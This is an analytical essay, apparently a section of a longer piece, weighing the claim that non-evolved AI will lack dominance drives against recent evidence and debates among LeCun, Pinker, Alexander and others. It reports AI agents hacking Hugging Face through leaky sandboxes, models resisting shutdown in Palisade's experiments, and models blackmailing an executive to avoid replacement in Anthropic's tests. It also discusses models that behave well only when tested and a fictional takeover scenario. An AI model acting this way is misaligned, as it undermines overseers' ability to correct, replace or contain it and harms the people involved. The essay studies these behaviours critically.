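In August 2025 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts, so that they would care for people even after surpassing them. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, and described hardwired guardrails as the machine equivalent of instincts or drives. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists simpler rules he would add, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

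LeCun's proposal differs from the evolutionary argument in Scientific American, which relies on machines lacking a drive to dominate. In his proposal, machines are safe because engineers add drives to obey and to care about people. Forgetting to add a drive does no harm under the evolutionary argument, but it could be disastrous in LeCun's design. Machines wouldn't need a hardwired drive to submit if lacking a drive to dominate were enough to make them safe.

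LeCun's 2022 paper also proposes hardwired costs corresponding to "pain," "hunger" and "instinctive fears," triggered by such things as low energy reserves. Before the 2019 exchange, he had told the BBC that people would not build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. The hardwired costs would help a robot avoid damage, but Byrnes points out that a machine motivated to avoid hunger has a reason to gain control over its own power supply. LeCun would then be relying on submission and empathy to outweigh such drives.

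"Submission to humans" also doesn't specify which humans the machine should obey. Bengio worried in 2019 that a single greedy person could unleash dangerous AI, and a perfectly submissive machine would not prevent that. LeCun seems to have ordinary management in mind. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who may be smarter than the scientists they work for, and says "we will still be their boss." But human staff have social motives that Byrnes says nobody knows how to build.

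### Rogue agents and bad design

LeCun thinks today's large language models lack the safety his design would provide. In the 2024 lecture, he said they "are not controllable" and mimic behavior from their training data. In a February 2026 dispute with Bengio, he called them unsafe because they imitate people. He sounded more relaxed in Seoul on 12 October 2026, when he said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

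Hinton, by contrast, still worries about instrumental goals. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his September 2026 warning that AI systems may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people. He said the systems' main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

Several incidents in 2026 bear on this disagreement, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview published on 1 October (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), LeCun called these incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and system design. He said the agents were doing what people had asked of them, but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed."

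LeCun may well be right about the cause, but an agent that does harm while doing what people asked, with no wish to dominate, is close to what Russell described. LeCun's diagnosis also weakens one of his main arguments from 2019, that only very stupid or incompetent people would build powerful machines without adequate safeguards. He now says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If leading labs can make such serious mistakes in building a sandbox, they could also make mistakes in designing guardrails.

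The incidents also make one of LeCun's 2019 replies to Russell out of date. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that, without even the beginnings of a design for one, they were "arguing about the sex of angels." Developers now deploy autonomous agents, but these are built on language models, so they don't test LeCun's own design.

### Has anyone tested the design?

LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. The company promises AI systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions within guardrails, but it does not appear to have published a safety test of such a system. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, found that by mid-November 2026 AMI Labs had announced no products, models or benchmark results, although researchers affiliated with it had published papers on world models.

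A convincing test would be hard to design. According to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge whether a world model is fit for safety-critical uses. *LeWAM* (2026), which applies LeCun's preferred type of world model to robot planning, warns that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms.

The closest thing to a test comes from outside AMI Labs. Kim and colleagues, at two American universities and Toyota, used a world model of LeCun's type to park simulated vehicles from camera images. The model predicts an abstract summary of what will happen, which doesn't directly show whether a truck will hit something, so they trained additional networks to extract the vehicle's motion and the location of obstacles. They also measured how far off the motion predictions tended to be. Their safety shield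 accepts a plan only if it stays within the limits after allowing for errors of that size and leaves the vehicle a safe way to stop.

The system broke a safety limit in 34.4 percent of tractor-trailer trials without the shield. The researchers saw no violations in 288 trials with the shield, including those with the tractor-trailer, and the share of successful tractor-trailer parkings rose from 60.4 to 82.3 percent. The true violation rate could still be about 1 percent, and the method assumes that obstacles stay still.

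These results support LeCun's view that guardrails can make a planning machine much safer. They also show that a world model and a planner aren't enough by themselves, since the same system without the shield was unsafe about a third of the time. The researchers could state their rules in terms of physical measurements: don't hit anything, don't leave the parking area and don't let the trailer jackknife. Engineers have no comparable way to measure submission or empathy, so they can't yet build a similar shield to enforce them.

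## The evolutionary argument in later debates

LeCun kept making the evolutionary argument while he worked on his design. In a 2023 Twitter post, he wrote that humans will remain the "apex species" even after machines surpass them in intelligence, because the apex species is the one that sets the agenda. Some people want to dominate, he argued, because evolution made humans a social species with hierarchies, as it did chimpanzees and wolves. Orangutans are clever but not social, so they lack the drive to dominate.

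Life in ranked groups is a better explanation for the drive to dominate than the survival instinct cited in the 2019 article. LeCun also compared future AI systems to human staff. But a leader can fire disloyal staff, and courts and colleagues also restrain them. Their good behavior doesn't show what a much more capable assistant would do without those restraints.

Zador's position here is the one he stated in 2019. Pinker had his own version of the argument before Zador and LeCun published theirs, so his later statements share their reasoning but don't depend on their article. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination." Commenters quoted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* objected that he seemed not to know about instrumental convergence. A year later, in a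 passage reprinted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained more broadly that discussions of AI and extinction were "unmoored from evolutionary biology," cognitive psychology and the history of technology.

### Are AI systems under selection?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used evolution to argue against the skeptics. He argued that competition between companies and between armies will favor AI systems that deceive people and gain power. If he is right, machines could acquire selfish drives in much the way animals did.

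Natural selection requires individuals that vary, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and some traits that lead to more copies than others. It does not require genes or sex. Suppose one variant of a program gets 10 percent more copies than its rivals in every round of copying. If it starts as 1 percent of the population, it will reach half after about 48 rounds, whether or not anyone intended that.

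Today's AI systems meet all three conditions to some degree. They vary because developers release many models and customize them for different uses. They inherit traits because developers often start a new model from an old one's internal settings or train it on an old one's output. They differ in reproductive success because companies run millions of copies of a popular model and retire unpopular ones. But people make most of the choices in each case.

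The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry build their answer to Hendrycks on that fact. In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in Philosophical Studies, they accept that AI development may satisfy the minimal definition of natural selection. But they borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that it becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents with foresight. On this view, developers can select for docility, obedience and lack of aggression, as breeders of domestic animals do. Even intense market competition need not favor selfish machines, they argue, because a company that sells a disobedient assistant will lose customers to one that sells an obedient assistant.

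The comparison with breeding has limits. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army might want something similar from AI. Breeders can also select only for what they observe. Similarly, testing can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when tested. A sufficiently capable AI might work out what its developers are looking for and behave accordingly, which a sheep can't do with a farmer.

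Friederich and Boudry concede that AI systems could become a grave danger to human societies if they "went feral," reproducing on their own and competing without human supervision. The argument resumed in 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, to which Boudry replied. The effects of selection depend largely on who controls the copying. As long as people decide which systems to copy, selection mostly favors what people want, or what they think they are getting, but if the systems made those decisions, it would favor whatever produced more copies.

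Zador and LeCun's premise that AI did not go through natural selection is true of the past, in the sense they meant, but it may not remain true. Their conclusion therefore also depends on people keeping control of how AI systems reproduce.

### Motives learned from human text

A machine could also acquire evolved motives from human writing. Natural selection gave people motives such as fear, rivalry and ambition, which they write about, and developers train language models to predict that writing. To continue a story about a prisoner facing execution, a model needs some internal representation of how a person behaves when threatened with death. Developers then train the model further to play one character, a helpful assistant, but it retains what it learned about other characters.

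Developers who train a model on human writing may pass on human motives without meaning to. This possibility doesn't contradict Zador and LeCun's history of AI, but it weakens what they infer from it, because when they allowed for drives that people give to machines, they were thinking of deliberate design. LeCun now partly accepts this possibility, since he complains that language models imitate people.

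A model can predict a motive without having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The distinction matters less once a model acts as an agent, because if it plays a threatened character and its output controls a computer, the character's actions have real effects. But human writing is also full of loyalty, kindness and people who accept being replaced at work, so we can't infer which motives a model picked up just from the fact that it learned from people.

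Some people have the opposite worry, that AI motives will be too alien. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this a central argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that AI systems with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, safety depends on how a system behaves when it has a real chance to do harm, and knowing whether its origin is human-like or alien isn't enough to predict that.

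### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether language models act to stay in operation. They gave models a series of simple tasks and let them learn that their computer would shut down before they finished. The models could interfere with the shutdown. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs, even though it was instructed to allow the shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more models and more versions of the instructions, reported rates as high as 97 percent.

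These models may have been trying to finish their tasks, with no concern for their own survival. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the early version and pointed out that it told the models both to complete the tasks and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. The Palisade team likewise found that resistance depended on how clear the instruction was. But it also depended on how strongly the wording evoked self-preservation, which is harder to explain if the models cared only about the tasks.

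Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models do when someone plans to replace them. The researchers had 16 models handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive intended to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 percent. The company's new goals also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, which gave it an instrumental reason to resist. But some models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers removed this conflict and left only the threat of replacement. An agent that wanted to survive only to pursue its goal should have had less reason to resist a successor with the same goal.

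One explanation is that the models had picked up something like a wish to survive. Another is that they recognized the beginning of a familiar story and continued it, since the researchers had deliberately left them few other options. The researchers checked whether Claude Opus 4 took the scenario to be real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that it was knowingly acting out a fiction, though the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

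Both experiments show that a system that never evolved can behave as if it wants to stay on. The percentages don't show how often current systems would do the same in ordinary use, because the experiments used artificial situations and models that newer ones have since replaced. What to call the behavior is more disputed. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that instrumental convergence is too vague to have produced real predictions about AI, and criticizes people who used it to explain the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the right explanation, an engineer who assumed that a system without an evolved survival instinct wouldn't act to stay on would have predicted these results badly.

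### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

The longest recent dispute over these ideas began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote "AI 2027," an April 2025 forecast with one ending in which AI exterminates humanity.

Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he explains that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards "zingers and gotchas" and engages "the psychology of dominance." He accepts that AI has real dangers but stands by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous," beginning with the paperclip maker. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November.

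Part of the quarrel was about Pinker's earlier charge that people who fear AI are projecting. Alexander had accused him of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is sound, but the charge of projection blurs it by explaining a belief through the psychology of the people who hold it. Pinker's 2015 remark about "female lines" is close to what Alexander objected to, but it falls well short of saying that people fear AI only because they are male.

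### What intelligence is

The letter lists four arguments against the doom scenarios. In the first, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This develops his old complaint about a "muzzy" conception of intelligence.

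In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he needs only the commonsense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. Progress may eventually level off, but he sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level.

Alexander also goes through Pinker's record. In 2022, Alexander expected larger models to learn to solve problems such as adding one trophy to two others on a table, and Pinker disagreed. GPT-4 could solve such problems, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. In 2023, Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially," but METR's measurements show that it did.

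Alexander answers the objection that intelligence is not one thing by pointing to *g*, the general factor psychologists use to describe how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He adds that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

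Alexander has the stronger case in this part of the dispute, at least on forecasting. The correlation among AI skills might exist simply because developers give newer models more computing power and data, which improve many skills at once. Even so, the correlation makes "more intelligent" a useful description, and people who used it predicted the last few years better than Pinker did. Pinker's point about observation still holds, because a machine can't deduce how a new drug will affect patients without data from somewhere, and needing that data may slow even a very capable machine.

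A general factor links abilities, not goals, so none of this shows what a machine would want. The factor is relevant to motive only indirectly, because a machine with broad abilities is more likely to notice useful instrumental goals.

### What the machine would want

Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) begins with the extermination scene from "AI 2027." In the scene, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have aligned it. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that the remaining humans are "too much of an impediment" and kills them. Pinker heads this part of the essay "Really? Really?", the words Alexander had said he would like to put to Pinker on a stage.

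The scene is far-fetched in places, but the machine, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, has no alpha-male drive to dominate. It kills people because they are in the way of its building program, so the evolutionary argument doesn't apply to it. Pinker's 2019 replies about testing and understanding are more relevant, but Alexander and his co-authors describe a machine that looks safe when people examine it. It could also understand what people want and still pursue something else.

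Pinker can fairly ask why the machine would cover the icecaps with factories. Doing so makes sense only for an agent with an enormous, open-ended goal, and no company would ask for that. Hollis Robbins, in a satirical review of the exchange written in the voice of Ayn Rand, describes Alexander as believing that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. The incidents and experiments of the past two years support a modest version of that belief, since models have done things nobody wanted while pursuing tasks people gave them. None has shown a model with a lasting goal of its own on anything like the scale of "AI 2027." The fact that drives come from evolution does not settle whether training will produce such goals, so Alexander and Pinker each need a further argument for their position.

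In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) also observes that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Motive is still part of Pinker's case. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces a 27 November interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

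### The odds of extinction

Pinker has more recently criticized numerical estimates of the risk. He reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Robbins quotes him calling such figures "moods with decimal points." Alan Winfield's list of five conditions for a catastrophe gives a way to check them. A total of one in three requires each condition to have a probability of about 80 percent given the ones before it, and a total of one in five requires about 72 percent. Someone who thinks a lasting, dangerous goal has only a 10 percent chance of arising can't reach either total, however confident they are about the other conditions. The estimates therefore rest partly on a judgment about AI's motives, and they are no more reliable than the evidence for that judgment.

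Pinker also points out that 2027 was only about six weeks away, though he notes that the forecasters' median dates were later than the year in their title. The passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, so the arrival of 2027 won't refute it.

### The statement on Anthropic

Five days before his long reply appeared, Pinker and some of the people he disagrees with signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using safety branding to court investors while weakening its safety pledges. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety organized the statement, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Pinker signed it though Hendrycks, who directs the center, had argued that evolution will make AI selfish.

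Signing doesn't commit Pinker to that view. The statement begins "Anthropic warns that" self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, which attributes the warning to the company. Someone who thinks the warning is mistaken can still object that Anthropic is racing to build what it describes as dangerous. The signatories had to agree on little, since they include both Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development.

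Pinker endorsed the claim that Anthropic is making a "reckless attempt to amass power." This is consistent with believing that machines have no wish for power, since the claim is about the people who build them. But recklessness implies that something could go badly wrong, and the comparison with food processors and table saws depended on engineers taking care. If Pinker thinks a leading AI company is reckless, he has less reason to assume that its engineers will build in adequate safeguards.
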